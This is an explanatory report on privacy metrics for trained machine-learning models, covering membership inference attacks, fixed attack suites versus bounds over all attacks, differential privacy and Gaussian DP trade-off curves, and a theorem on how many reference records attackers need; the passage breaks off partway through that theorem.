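# Measuring privacy in machine learning against all possible attacks rather than a fixed attack suite

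## What a privacy metric for a trained model measures

A privacy metric for a trained model is a number that summarises how much the traces of training records in the model reveal about the people in the data. One such trace is in the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower this loss, so the model usually ends up with a lower loss on its training examples than on new ones. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that language models and image generators can also reproduce training samples outright under repeated prompting.

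Most of these metrics rest on the membership inference attack, which takes a trained model and a record and guesses whether the record was in the training data. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this matters even though the attacker already holds the record. First, membership can itself be the secret. In the genetic studies that led to the first such attacks, in 2008, being in the case group meant having a rare medical condition. Second, membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so its success can be a sign that worse attacks, such as reconstructing whole records, may be possible.

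How much membership reveals depends on the data. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, accept that membership in a dataset of HIV patients exposes a diagnosis, but they doubt that membership reveals much else. They argue that an attacker can infer an unknown attribute with certainty only if the dataset covers the whole population, in which case everyone already knows who is in it. This objection is strong for a general customer database but weak for a patient cohort.

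### The membership game

To turn the guess into a measurement, researchers describe it as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, set out four versions. The one built around a single target record runs, in essence, like this:

1. The challenger draws a dataset at random from some population and picks a target record.
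2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the target record goes into the dataset, and on tails it stays out.
3. The challenger trains a model on the resulting dataset.
4. The attacker gets the target record and access to the model, and guesses "in" or "out".

Repeating the game many times gives two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker correctly flags as "in", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom et al., 2018) defines the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, which equals TPR minus FPR. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. An attacker who flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members is right 60% of the time and has an advantage of 0.2.

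Advantage is an average, so it can hide the people most exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same overall success rate, but the first is a serious breach for a few people and the second is practically useless.

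Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and attacked it with a simple rule that labels an image a member if its loss is low. The rule was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable. At a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of non-members, it identified no members. The researchers recommended reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, and this has become the convention.

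The convention matters even more when members are rare. Suppose one candidate in ten is a member, as Jebreel and colleagues assume. The attacker with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% then flags 6 members and 36 non-members out of every 100 candidates, so six in seven of its accusations are false. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if at least 95% of its accusations are correct. By their formula, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% needs a TPR of about 17% to meet that standard.

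### Who the attacker is

These rates mean little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can see, know and control. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees its weights, as anyone who downloads an open model can. The attacker may know the training algorithm and have data similar to the training data. In the most demanding threat models, the attacker knows every training record except the target. Some threat models also let the attacker plant records in the training data or supply the training code.

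Researchers have disagreed about whether access to a model's weights helps an attacker. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derived, under a few assumptions about how the weights vary, that the best possible attack needs only the loss. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that this does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, where the best attack does need the weights. A good score against black-box attacks is therefore weak evidence of privacy for a model that anyone can download.

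An attacker with similar data can also train reference models, often called shadow models, some with the target record in their training data and some without it, to learn what loss to expect in either case. This helps because some records are harder to predict than others. A middling loss on an unusual record may be good evidence of membership, while the same loss on an easy record is evidence against it. Likelihood-ratio attacks, the strongest family in common use, are based on this comparison. Training the shadow models can take a lot of computation. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 of them for some of the experiments in *Lost in the Averages*.

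Differential privacy (DP) is a proved limit on how much adding or removing one record can change the distribution of a training method's output. Its parameters are ε, where smaller means stricter, and δ, a small slack term. Because the limit applies to the output, it holds against any attack that works from that output. The usual way to get such a limit is DP-SGD, which clips each example's contribution to each training step and adds random noise. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) note in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that for many tasks a strong guarantee, with ε around 1, requires enough noise to make the model worse.

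### A finite list of attacks and the supremum over all of them

An attack suite is a fixed, finite list of known attacks, A₁ to Aₖ, and a suite score is the best result that any of them achieves. The supremum over attacks is the highest success that any attack could reach under the stated threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With advantage as the measure of success, and with every attack in the suite permitted by the threat model, the two are related by

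max over i of Adv(Aᵢ) ≤ sup over all allowed A of Adv(A).

The score from a fixed suite of attacks is a lower bound on how much the model leaks under all allowed attacks, because the suite's attacks are among those allowed. Apart from chance error in a finite number of trials, a high score proves that the model leaks. A low score can occur either because the model leaks little or because the suite lacks an attack that would expose the leak.

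Evaluators mostly use fixed attack suites. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) proposes a suite of simple tests that compare a model's correctness, confidence or uncertainty on a record with a threshold. Sometimes the suite is a single attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses one shadow-model attack and acknowledges that the true risk may be higher than that attack captures.

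Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe SACRO-ML, a toolkit for the secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff must check every output before it leaves. They argue that staff need an upper bound on future risk because they cannot control what new attacks people will run on a model after its release. The toolkit therefore includes a "worst-case" attack that learns from the model's outputs on the real training and test records, which is more information than an outsider would have. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not cover all possible attackers, because the attack is still one classifier (by default a standard random forest) applied to the model's outputs.

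An attack-agnostic metric is either defined as the highest success any attack can achieve or comes with a proof that it bounds that value. Differential privacy (DP) is the best-known source of such metrics. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) offers another, which limits the gain from any inference attack by capping how much information the released predictions carry. The metric in *Better Membership Inference Privacy Measurement through Discrepancy* (Wu, Huang and Chaudhuri, 2024) is an upper bound on the advantage of a whole family of attacks. It covers far more attacks than a fixed suite does, but an attack outside the family can still exceed the bound.

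### One bit in one weight

A toy example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. A training method could set aside one patient's record, train on the others in the ordinary way, and then write a 1 into the last bit of one particular weight if the record was in the dataset and a 0 if it was not. If that weight feeds a part of the network that is switched off for every input, the bit never affects a prediction.

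Over 1,000 runs of the game, 500 with the record in the dataset and 500 without, the loss on the record has the same distribution in both cases. An attacker who flags the record whenever its loss falls below some threshold might flag it in 200 of the 500 runs that include it and, apart from chance variation, would also flag it in 200 of the 500 runs that don't. TPR and FPR are then both 40%, and the advantage is 0. Changing the threshold changes both rates equally. Reference models don't help, because their losses also look the same with and without the record. A suite of fifty loss-based attacks would therefore score 0.

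An attacker who opens the weights file and reads the bit is right all 1,000 times. This attacker has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the advantage is 1, the highest possible value, and the supremum is also 1. For an attacker who can only query the model, the supremum is 0 and the suite score is correct. A supremum is therefore meaningful only for a specified threat model.

A model like this would not arise by accident, but researchers have deliberately built similar ones. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, showed how a dishonest supplier of training code could hide compressed training data in the lowest bits of the weights. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, they overwrote 18 of the 32 bits in each weight they used, which reduced test accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, and recovered the hidden data perfectly. Song and Shokri (2019), in *Robust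 Membership Encoding*, hid only membership, one bit per record. On hospital data, they marked 10,000 records, a fifth of the training set, and later identified them with 97% precision. The model's test accuracy was the same as without the marks.

This kind of attack also works when the weights are hidden. Yeom and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant answers to secret queries, so that a model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs but reveals membership almost perfectly to anyone who holds the keys. All of these constructions need a colluding trainer. They are proof that the gap between a suite score and the supremum over all attacks can be as wide as possible, but we can't infer from them how wide it is for honestly trained models.

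### Worst case over what?

"Worst case" can refer to the attack, the record, or the rest of the dataset, and people often confuse these meanings when discussing privacy metrics.

A privacy metric can cover every possible attack or only a fixed list. A metric limited to a list can miss a leak, as in the example of the bit in the weight, where the evaluators had the right record and lacked only the right attack.

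A privacy metric can describe either the most exposed person or the average one. Aerni and colleagues show the danger of averaging with a "name and shame" method, which outputs 1 if one fixed person is in the data and 0 otherwise, so its output directly reveals that person's membership. But if an evaluator pools the results over a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate (TPR) can exceed its false positive rate (FPR) by at most 1 in 50,000, and the method passes. Adding more people improves the score further without protecting the exposed person. Reporting TPR at a low FPR does not fix this, because the results are still pooled.

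A record's privacy risk can depend on the rest of the dataset, since an outlier in one sample may be unremarkable in another. A metric averaged over many samples may therefore not describe the risk in the data that actually went into the model. Evaluators usually train their test models on many random samples, and Guépin and colleagues compared that practice with keeping the real dataset fixed and varying only the model's random starting weights. Using Synthpop, a synthetic data generator, with 1,000 records from the Adult dataset of personal information, they found that the usual averaging rated as low risk 94% of the records that were at high risk in the real dataset. This miss rate ranged from 67% to 94% across the two generators and two datasets they tried.

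A metric can take the worst case over attacks, records or datasets without doing so for all three. An auditor who plants the most conspicuous record possible and then runs a single attack takes the worst case over records but not over attacks. The supremum of Yeom and colleagues' advantage covers every attack but still averages over records and datasets. DP takes the worst case over all three, which is why its guarantees are so strong and also a reason they can look pessimistic. Choosing better records or datasets does not settle whether a fixed attack suite is enough.

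Advocates of measuring privacy against all attacks argue that a score from a finite suite is a weak guarantee because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. They say a privacy metric should instead be the supremum over all attacks or a proved bound on it. Defenders of suites reply that they are easy to run, can test the threats a model will realistically face, and catch mistakes in proofs and code that a guarantee on paper cannot reveal. Critics of the guarantees also object that the noise needed to obtain them lowers accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues argue that even today's attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions, so defending against every conceivable attack means losing accuracy for protection that few people need.

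## The theory of the best possible attack and what a bound over all attacks guarantees

The supremum over attacks is a well-defined number, even though it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A membership inference attack is a statistical test, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which test is the best possible.

### An attack as a test between two distributions

Suppose the training method, the target record and the other records are all fixed. Training is still random, because of the starting weights and any noise the trainer adds, so two runs on the same data give different models. Let P be the distribution of what the attacker sees when the target record is in the training data, and Q the distribution when it is not. The attacker sees one output and guesses whether it came from P or Q.

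Suppose a method can release only four different outputs, with these probabilities:

| Output | With the record (P) | Without the record (Q) | P divided by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| D | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

A deterministic attack is a choice of which outputs to flag as "in". Its TPR is the sum of the P column over the flagged outputs, and its FPR is the sum of the Q column. There are 16 such attacks, and the best is to flag A and B, for a TPR of 70%, an FPR of 30% and an advantage of 0.4. A randomized attack is a mixture of these 16, so its advantage can't exceed that of the best one. The supremum over all attacks is therefore exactly 0.4. An evaluator whose suite contained only "flag B" and "flag B or C" would report 0.1.

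The Neyman–Pearson lemma is the general result that, among all tests with a given FPR, the one with the highest TPR flags the outputs with the largest likelihood ratio, P divided by Q. Flagging an output adds its Q probability to the FPR and its P probability to the TPR, so the attacker should start with the outputs that add the most TPR per unit of FPR. With an FPR limit of 10%, the attacker above flags A and gets a TPR of 40%.

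An attacker who wants the largest advantage should flag every output whose ratio is above 1. The resulting advantage is the total variation distance between P and Q:

sup over all A of Adv(A) = TV(P, Q) = the largest value of P(R) − Q(R) over all sets of outputs R.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they never overlap. In the earlier example of a membership bit in one weight, the distributions of the weights file never overlap, so the distance is 1 for an attacker who can read the weights. The distributions of the model's predictions are identical, so the distance is 0 for an attacker who can only query the model. The threat model determines which of these counts as the output.

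For a real neural network, nobody can write down P or Q. The output may be millions of weights, and each sample requires a full training run, so estimating the supremum from samples is also hard. But one can prove an upper bound on how far apart P and Q are without knowing either.

### The trade-off curve

Advantage is one number, and it can hide what happens at a low FPR. The trade-off curve keeps the whole picture. For each FPR α, it gives the lowest rate of missed members that any attack can reach:

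f(α) = the smallest value of 1 − TPR among all attacks with FPR ≤ α.

In the four-output example, f is 60% at an FPR of 10%, 30% at an FPR of 30%, and 10% at an FPR of 60%. With perfect privacy, the curve would be the straight line 1 − α, since the attacker could do no better than flagging people at random. The largest vertical gap between that line and the curve is the maximum advantage.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, defined privacy directly in terms of this curve. A method satisfies their f-DP if, for every two datasets that differ in one record, its trade-off curve never falls below a chosen curve f. They justify using a whole curve with a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1950. If the curve for one pair of distributions never rises above the curve for another, some randomised procedure can turn the first pair into the second. The trade-off curve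 therefore fully describes how easy two distributions are to tell apart, which no single pair of ε and δ does.

### Differential privacy as a limit on every attack

The formal definition of differential privacy does not mention attackers. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

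When δ is 0, researchers call this pure DP.

Since an attack amounts to a set of flagged outputs, the definition covers every attack. Let E be the outputs that some attack flags as "in", let D be the dataset with the target record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. The left-hand probability is then the attack's TPR and the right-hand one is its FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

A mirror inequality comes from the outputs that the attack does not flag, with the two datasets swapped:

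1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

The chance that a test correctly labels a non-member as a non-member is at most e^ε times the chance that it wrongly labels a member as a non-member, plus δ. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define DP directly as limits of this kind on every possible test, without going through output sets.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a cap on advantage:

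Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference* for a game in which members and non-members are drawn independently from the same population. It is tighter than the earlier bound of e^ε − 1 from Yeom and colleagues. At ε = 1, the earlier bound is 1.72, which is no limit because advantage cannot exceed 1, while the newer one is 0.46.

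For pure DP, the cap cannot be tightened further, because some methods reach it. One such method publishes the target's true membership status with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite status otherwise. At ε = 1, the published status is correct 73% of the time. An attacker who believes it has a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%, so the attacker's advantage is 0.46, which equals the cap.

### What ε = 1 and ε = 8 allow

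At an FPR of 0.1% and with the common choice of δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 caps the TPR at 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.27%. At that FPR, even the best possible attack flags members less than three times as often as non-members.

At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the first inequality caps TPR at 298%, which doesn't limit the attacker. The mirror inequality is slightly tighter, since it requires the attacker to miss at least (1 − 0.001 − 0.00001) / 2,981, or 0.034%, of the members. That still allows a TPR of 99.97%, so on this evidence ε = 8 gives practically no protection.

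But the pair (8, 0.00001) is a very incomplete description of most methods that have it. Consider the Gaussian mechanism, which adds bell-curve noise to a statistic computed from the data and is the building block of DP-SGD. Attacking it is as hard as looking at a single number and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. A method with this guarantee satisfies μ-Gaussian DP, or μ-GDP. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the highest TPR that any attack can reach is

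TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

Dong and colleagues also give the formula that links μ to ε and δ:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Setting ε = 8 and μ = 1.67 gives a δ of about 0.00001. At an FPR of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, so the highest possible TPR is Φ(−1.42), or about 8%. The same (ε, δ) pair can therefore give a TPR cap of 99.97% or 8%, depending on what else one knows about the method.

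The table below shows the same calculation for other values of ε, always with δ = 0.00001. The values of μ come from the conversion table in Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*.

| ε | μ | Highest TPR at FPR 0.1%, from the pair alone | The same, from the Gaussian curve | Highest advantage, from the pair alone | The same, from the Gaussian curve |
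|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 0.999 | 0.60 |

The gap exists because a Gaussian mechanism satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs, and each pair gives a useful bound on a different part of the curve. The mechanism with μ = 1.67 is also (4, 0.026)-differentially private. This pair would not normally be reported by itself, because a δ of 0.026 would permit a method that publishes 2.6% of its records outright. But it is the pair that matters at an FPR of 0.1%, where it caps the TPR at 54.6 × 0.1% + 2.6%, or about 8%.

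An 8% ceiling is still not negligible, because the best possible attack on this mechanism could expose a small share of members with near certainty. At an FPR of 0.01%, the mechanism allows a TPR of about 2%. If one candidate in ten is a member, roughly 96% of the attacker's accusations at that FPR would be correct, which exceeds the 95% standard Jebreel and colleagues set for a reliable attack.

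Gomez and colleagues point out that values of ε are comparable only at the same δ, which researchers usually set according to the size of the dataset. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.26 versus 1.31). They propose computing the full trade-off curve numerically and reporting the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it. For DP-SGD with a noise level of at least 2 and at least 400 training steps, they found that this μ describes the whole curve almost perfectly, overstating the maximum advantage by at most two percentage points.

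The proposal does not fit every method. If a proof establishes only one (ε, δ) pair, the pessimistic figure is correct, because some method with exactly that pair leaks that much. For regulators whose guidelines already use pure ε, Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion, or ε/3 where very unlikely events don't matter.

### What a bound over all attacks buys

The derivation of the TPR bounds made no assumption about how an attack works or how much computing power it uses. The bounds therefore also apply to attacks that nobody has invented yet, since any attack is a rule for flagging some outputs. By contrast, the ε that an attack suite can demonstrate can rise whenever someone adds a test. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, propose that designers try to lower this ε, and they acknowledge that it is a "moving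 target".

The bound also holds after any later processing of the output. Suppose someone compresses a differentially private model, fine-tunes it on other data or uses it to generate synthetic records, and an attacker then attacks the result. The processing and the attack together form one procedure that takes the original model and outputs a guess, so the bound covers it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou with this way of limiting what a test can achieve.

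The bound also holds for attackers with side information. The proof is about two fixed datasets, so it covers an attacker who knows every record except the target's. For an attacker who knows less, averaging both sides of the inequality over the possible datasets preserves it. This averaging requires the other records to have the same distribution whether or not the target is included, a condition that causes problems later in the report.

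Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, express the same protection as a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. Under pure DP, an attacker who starts with a suspicion p that someone is in the data can end with a suspicion of at most

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)).

Someone who starts with a 10% belief can get no higher than 23% when ε = 1, but can reach 99.7% when ε = 8. Kazan and colleagues also warn against reading (ε, δ)-DP as pure DP that fails with probability δ. A manager who sees a noisy count of employees' survey answers might start with a 50% belief about one employee's answer. With pure DP at ε = 0.1, that belief always stays between about 48% and 52%. When δ is one in ten million instead of zero, Kazan and colleagues could prove only that this holds with a probability of at least 99%.

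Guarantees over all attacks also add up across releases. If an organisation trains two models on the same data with independent noise, one with parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and the other with (ε₂, δ₂), then (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) bounds any attacker who holds both models. DP-SGD depends on this, because each of its thousands of training steps is a small noisy release and the privacy proof adds them together. Trade-off curves give a tighter total. Two Gaussian mechanisms with μ = 0.27 combine into one with μ = √(0.27² + 0.27²) = 0.38, which allows a TPR of 0.34% at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding up the corresponding ε and δ values would allow 0.74%. Attack suite scores can't be combined this way, so two models that each pass a suite have no guarantee against an attacker who compares them.

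A limit on membership inference also limits more ambitious attacks, such as reconstructing a person's record from a model. An attacker can turn any reconstruction attack into a membership test by running it and flagging the person if the reconstruction is correct. The test's TPR is the reconstruction's success rate when the record is in the training data, and its FPR is how often a guess made without the person's data would be right. Any bound on TPR and FPR therefore also applies to the success rate and this baseline.

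Gomez and colleagues apply their table of TPR and FPR values in this way to reconstruction, inferring an unknown attribute and singling out one person's record. For the mechanism with μ = 1.67, an attacker who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reconstructing the data by guessing can succeed at most 8% of the time. A yes-or-no attribute that the attacker could guess half the time is much less safe, since the attacker can succeed up to 95% of the time.

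The baseline matters because some inferences about people don't depend on their data. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, anyone can infer that a particular smoker is at higher risk, whether or not that smoker took part. Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024), in *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, criticise an existing measure of reconstruction risk for counting such inferences as leaks. They propose a measure that subtracts the attacker's success on people who were not in the data, and prove that DP bounds this measure for any attack.

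### Where the guarantee stops

A DP guarantee protects one unit of data, and the unit may be smaller than a person. If the unit is a record and a patient has ten records, the patient's protection is much weaker than the guarantee for one record. Dong and colleagues proved that a method with μ-GDP for one record has kμ-GDP for a group of k records. With μ = 0.5 per record, the best attack on a single record has a TPR of at most 0.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. For all ten records together, μ is 5 and the maximum TPR is 97%. Kazan and colleagues note that deployed systems often protect one user, or one user per day, and with the daily unit a person's exposure can grow with every day of use.

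Researchers define "differ in one record" in two ways. Some add or remove a record, and others swap one record for another. A swap is one removal and one addition, so a method with pure ε = 1 for adding or removing a record may have an ε of up to 2 for swaps.

Humphries and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection. In the standard game, a coin decides whether the target record goes into the training data. They argue that a real attacker instead faces a model that already exists and must decide whether a given record came from its training data or from somewhere else. If the training data differ systematically from everyone else's, no value of ε limits the attacker's success. In their thought experiment, the training set contains only very bright images and all other images are dark, so an attacker who flags bright images has an advantage of 1 without looking at the model.

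The researchers then built an artificial dataset in which the 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members had the same kinds of features but opposite labels. They trained a network on the members with ε = 0.1, for which their own bound caps the advantage at 0.05. Two standard attacks, one based on the loss and one on shadow models, reached an advantage close to 1. When they split the same data at random instead, the advantage was close to 0. The model performed equally well on training data and on test data from the same source, so the analyst would have seen no sign of a problem. When they divided real datasets, such as census records, into unlike groups, members were also much easier to identify than in earlier work.

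This experiment does not contradict the DP guarantee, which is only that removing any one person from the training data would hardly have changed the model. The attackers picked up the labelling habit of the whole training population. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Any useful model that predicts blood pressure for patients with one chronic disease will fit those patients better than other people, so anyone can use it to judge who might have been in the study.

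When a clinic trains a model on its own patients, other people may be able to identify someone as a patient, and withdrawing that person's record would not have prevented it. An attack test that uses the clinic's real patients and real non-patients would detect this exposure, but ε would not reflect it. This is an advantage of attack suites, although the score alone does not show whether the model leaked information or the two groups merely looked different. The evaluator can check by also running an attack that has no access to the model.

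Records in the training data can also depend on each other. Relatives share genes, and people in one household catch the same infections, so one person's record can reveal something about another's. Kazan and colleagues describe three ways researchers handle this. Some assume an attacker who already knows all the other records, some assume that records are independent, and others compare what the attacker believes with what the same attacker would have believed if the person's record had been left out. They note that independence is a poor assumption for data on a contagious disease. Treating a family as a group of k records gives a valid but weaker bound.

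The guarantee also depends on what the proof treats as the output. Modi and colleagues write the true ε of a method as

ε*(δ) = log of the supremum, over all neighbouring D and D′ and all sets of outputs E, of (Pr[M(D) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[M(D′) ∈ E].

The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step. If the developer publishes only the final model, the attacker has fewer sets E to choose from, and the true ε may be well below the proved one. An attacker may also see more than the proof assumes. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues list errors in the code, computation time and memory use as threats that the standard bounds don't cover. For example, the proof leaves out how long training took, so the proved ε does not apply to an attacker who can observe it.

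### Definitions that cover every attack but not every dataset

Some researchers have kept DP's bound over all attacks but relaxed its requirement to hold for the worst-case records and datasets, hoping to lose less accuracy to noise.

*Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) studies a game in which the training records are independent draws from one population. The attacker sees the model's weights, may also know the training method and the population, and must decide whether a test record is a random member of the training set or a fresh draw from the population. The paper defines "membership inference security" in terms of the highest accuracy any attack can achieve. When members and non-members are equally likely and both kinds of error count equally, this security equals 1 minus the maximum advantage.

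Some of their results hold without added noise. For training methods that depend on the data only through averages, they proved that the maximum advantage shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of records, so quadrupling the data halves this limit. For discrete data, such as many tables, they found the largest advantage possible under any training method. Under certain assumptions, it shrinks at the same rate and is larger for more diverse populations. They also proved that when a regression model fits its training data too closely, an attack based on the loss can be almost perfect.

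The weakness of this definition is that it averages over members, so the "name and shame" method, which exposes one person completely, would have a security of almost 1 on a dataset of 50,000 records.

η-membership inference privacy is defined for a method that trains on a random half of a fixed dataset. The method has this property if, for every record in the dataset, no attacker can guess whether the record was in the training half with a probability above 1/2 + η. Izzo and colleagues, who introduced the definition, proved that the best attacker picks whichever answer is more likely given the output, and that the guarantee still holds after later processing. Pure DP implies this property, with η = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) − 1/2. At ε = 1 this limits the attacker to 73% accuracy, the same figure as for the method that sometimes lies about membership.

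An average attack accuracy close to 1/2 does not imply pure DP. A counterexample is a method that publishes each training record with a very small probability. The attacker's average accuracy barely rises above 1/2, yet no finite ε satisfies pure DP, because a record can only appear in the output if it was in the data. The method does satisfy (0, δ)-DP with δ equal to the publication probability, so the example mainly shows why δ should be far below one over the number of records.

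Another example shows that the definition does not protect people across repeated releases. Suppose an organisation trains on a random half of its records and announces whether the number of members among Ben and Carla is odd or even. This reveals nothing about either of them alone, because each is as likely to be in as out whatever the answer. Suppose it later announces the same for Ann, Ben and Carla, which on its own reveals almost nothing about any one person. Each announcement passes Izzo and colleagues' definition with η close to 0, but together they reveal whether Ann was in the training data. She was if the two answers differ, and was not if they match. Neither announcement satisfies DP for any finite ε and any δ below 1, because with the other records fixed, adding one of the people counted always changes the answer. An organisation that releases a single model may accept the weaker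 definition, but one that keeps publishing models from the same data cannot rely on it.

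## A theorem on how much current attacks may be missing

The Neyman–Pearson test is the best possible attack for someone who knows exactly how the output behaves with and without the target record. Real attackers have to learn this from data, usually reference records from the same population as the training set. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that in some settings an attacker needs far more reference records than the training set contains. Established attacks use only about as many as it contains. The theorem is the strongest theoretical reason to expect better attacks than the ones evaluators now run.

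### A noisy average and an attacker with reference records

The "model" in the theorem is just an average. The training set has n records, each a list of d numbers from a Gaussian population with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The algorithm releases

μ̂ = (average of the n records) + ρZ,

where Z is random noise with the same covariance as the population. In units of each feature's standard deviation, averaging leaves an error of 1/√n and the noise adds an error of ρ. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.1, so the release is about as accurate as a plain average of 100 records.

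The attacker sees the release, a target record and m reference records. The target is either a random member of the training set or a fresh draw from the population. The attacker succeeds if its TPR is at least 51% and its FPR is at most 49%. This is only slightly better than random guessing, which makes it more striking when an attacker cannot achieve it.

An attacker who knows μ and Σ can use the optimal test, which flags the target record X when the score

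(X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ)

is high enough. If the features are independent, the score multiplies the record's deviation from the population mean by the release's deviation, divides by the variance, and adds up the results over all features. A member pulls the average slightly towards itself, so its products tend to be positive, while a non-member's products average out to zero.

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculated how exposed each record is to this test. For a plain average, a record's exposure is its squared distance from the population mean, with each feature rescaled by its variance, divided by the number of records, so unusual records are easier to detect. With 1,000 records and 5,000 features, their formula gives a maximum advantage of about 0.74 for a typical record.

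With added noise, a typical member's score is about √(d / (n + n²ρ²)) standard deviations higher than a non-member's. The attack therefore works only if d is at least about as large as n + n²ρ², which is 1.01 million in the example. With 4 million features, the gap is two standard deviations and the best advantage is about 0.68.

### The number of reference records needed

Haghifam and colleagues proved that an attacker who must learn about the population from samples may need on the order of n + n²ρ² samples to clear the 51/49 bar, even when there are enough features for the fully informed attacker to succeed. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million reference records, or 100 times the size of the training set, up to a constant factor. Having more features doesn't reduce this number.

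The attacker needs most of these records to learn the covariance. An attacker who knows Σ but not μ needs only about n or 1/ρ² reference records, whichever is smaller. The table compares the two cases for n = 10,000, again ignoring constant factors.

| ρ | Records needed if the covariance is unknown | Records needed if the covariance is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
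| 0.1 | 1,010,000 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 9,010,000 | 11 |

An attacker with enough data can succeed without knowing the covariance Σ. Haghifam and colleagues describe an attack that uses about d reference records to estimate Σ, a smaller batch to estimate μ, and one more record to compare with the target. When d is close to n + n²ρ², the attack needs about as many records as the theorem requires, so the result is tight up to constants. When d is much larger, nobody knows whether another attack could use fewer records. They also proved that estimating the score directly still takes about d records, even though the score is a single number and Σ is a huge matrix.

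### Why the covariance is so hard to learn

Suppose 100 of the 4 million features vary far more than the rest, as incomes in dollars vary more than yes-or-no answers. An attacker who skips the rescaling by Σ⁻¹ gets a score that depends almost entirely on those 100 features. The gap between members and non-members falls from 2 standard deviations to 0.01 standard deviations, and the advantage falls from 0.68 to 0.004.

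In this example the attacker could easily spot the 100 features and rescale them. The proof uses populations where the high-variance directions are random mixtures of all the features, so looking at one feature at a time does not reveal them. It has six steps:

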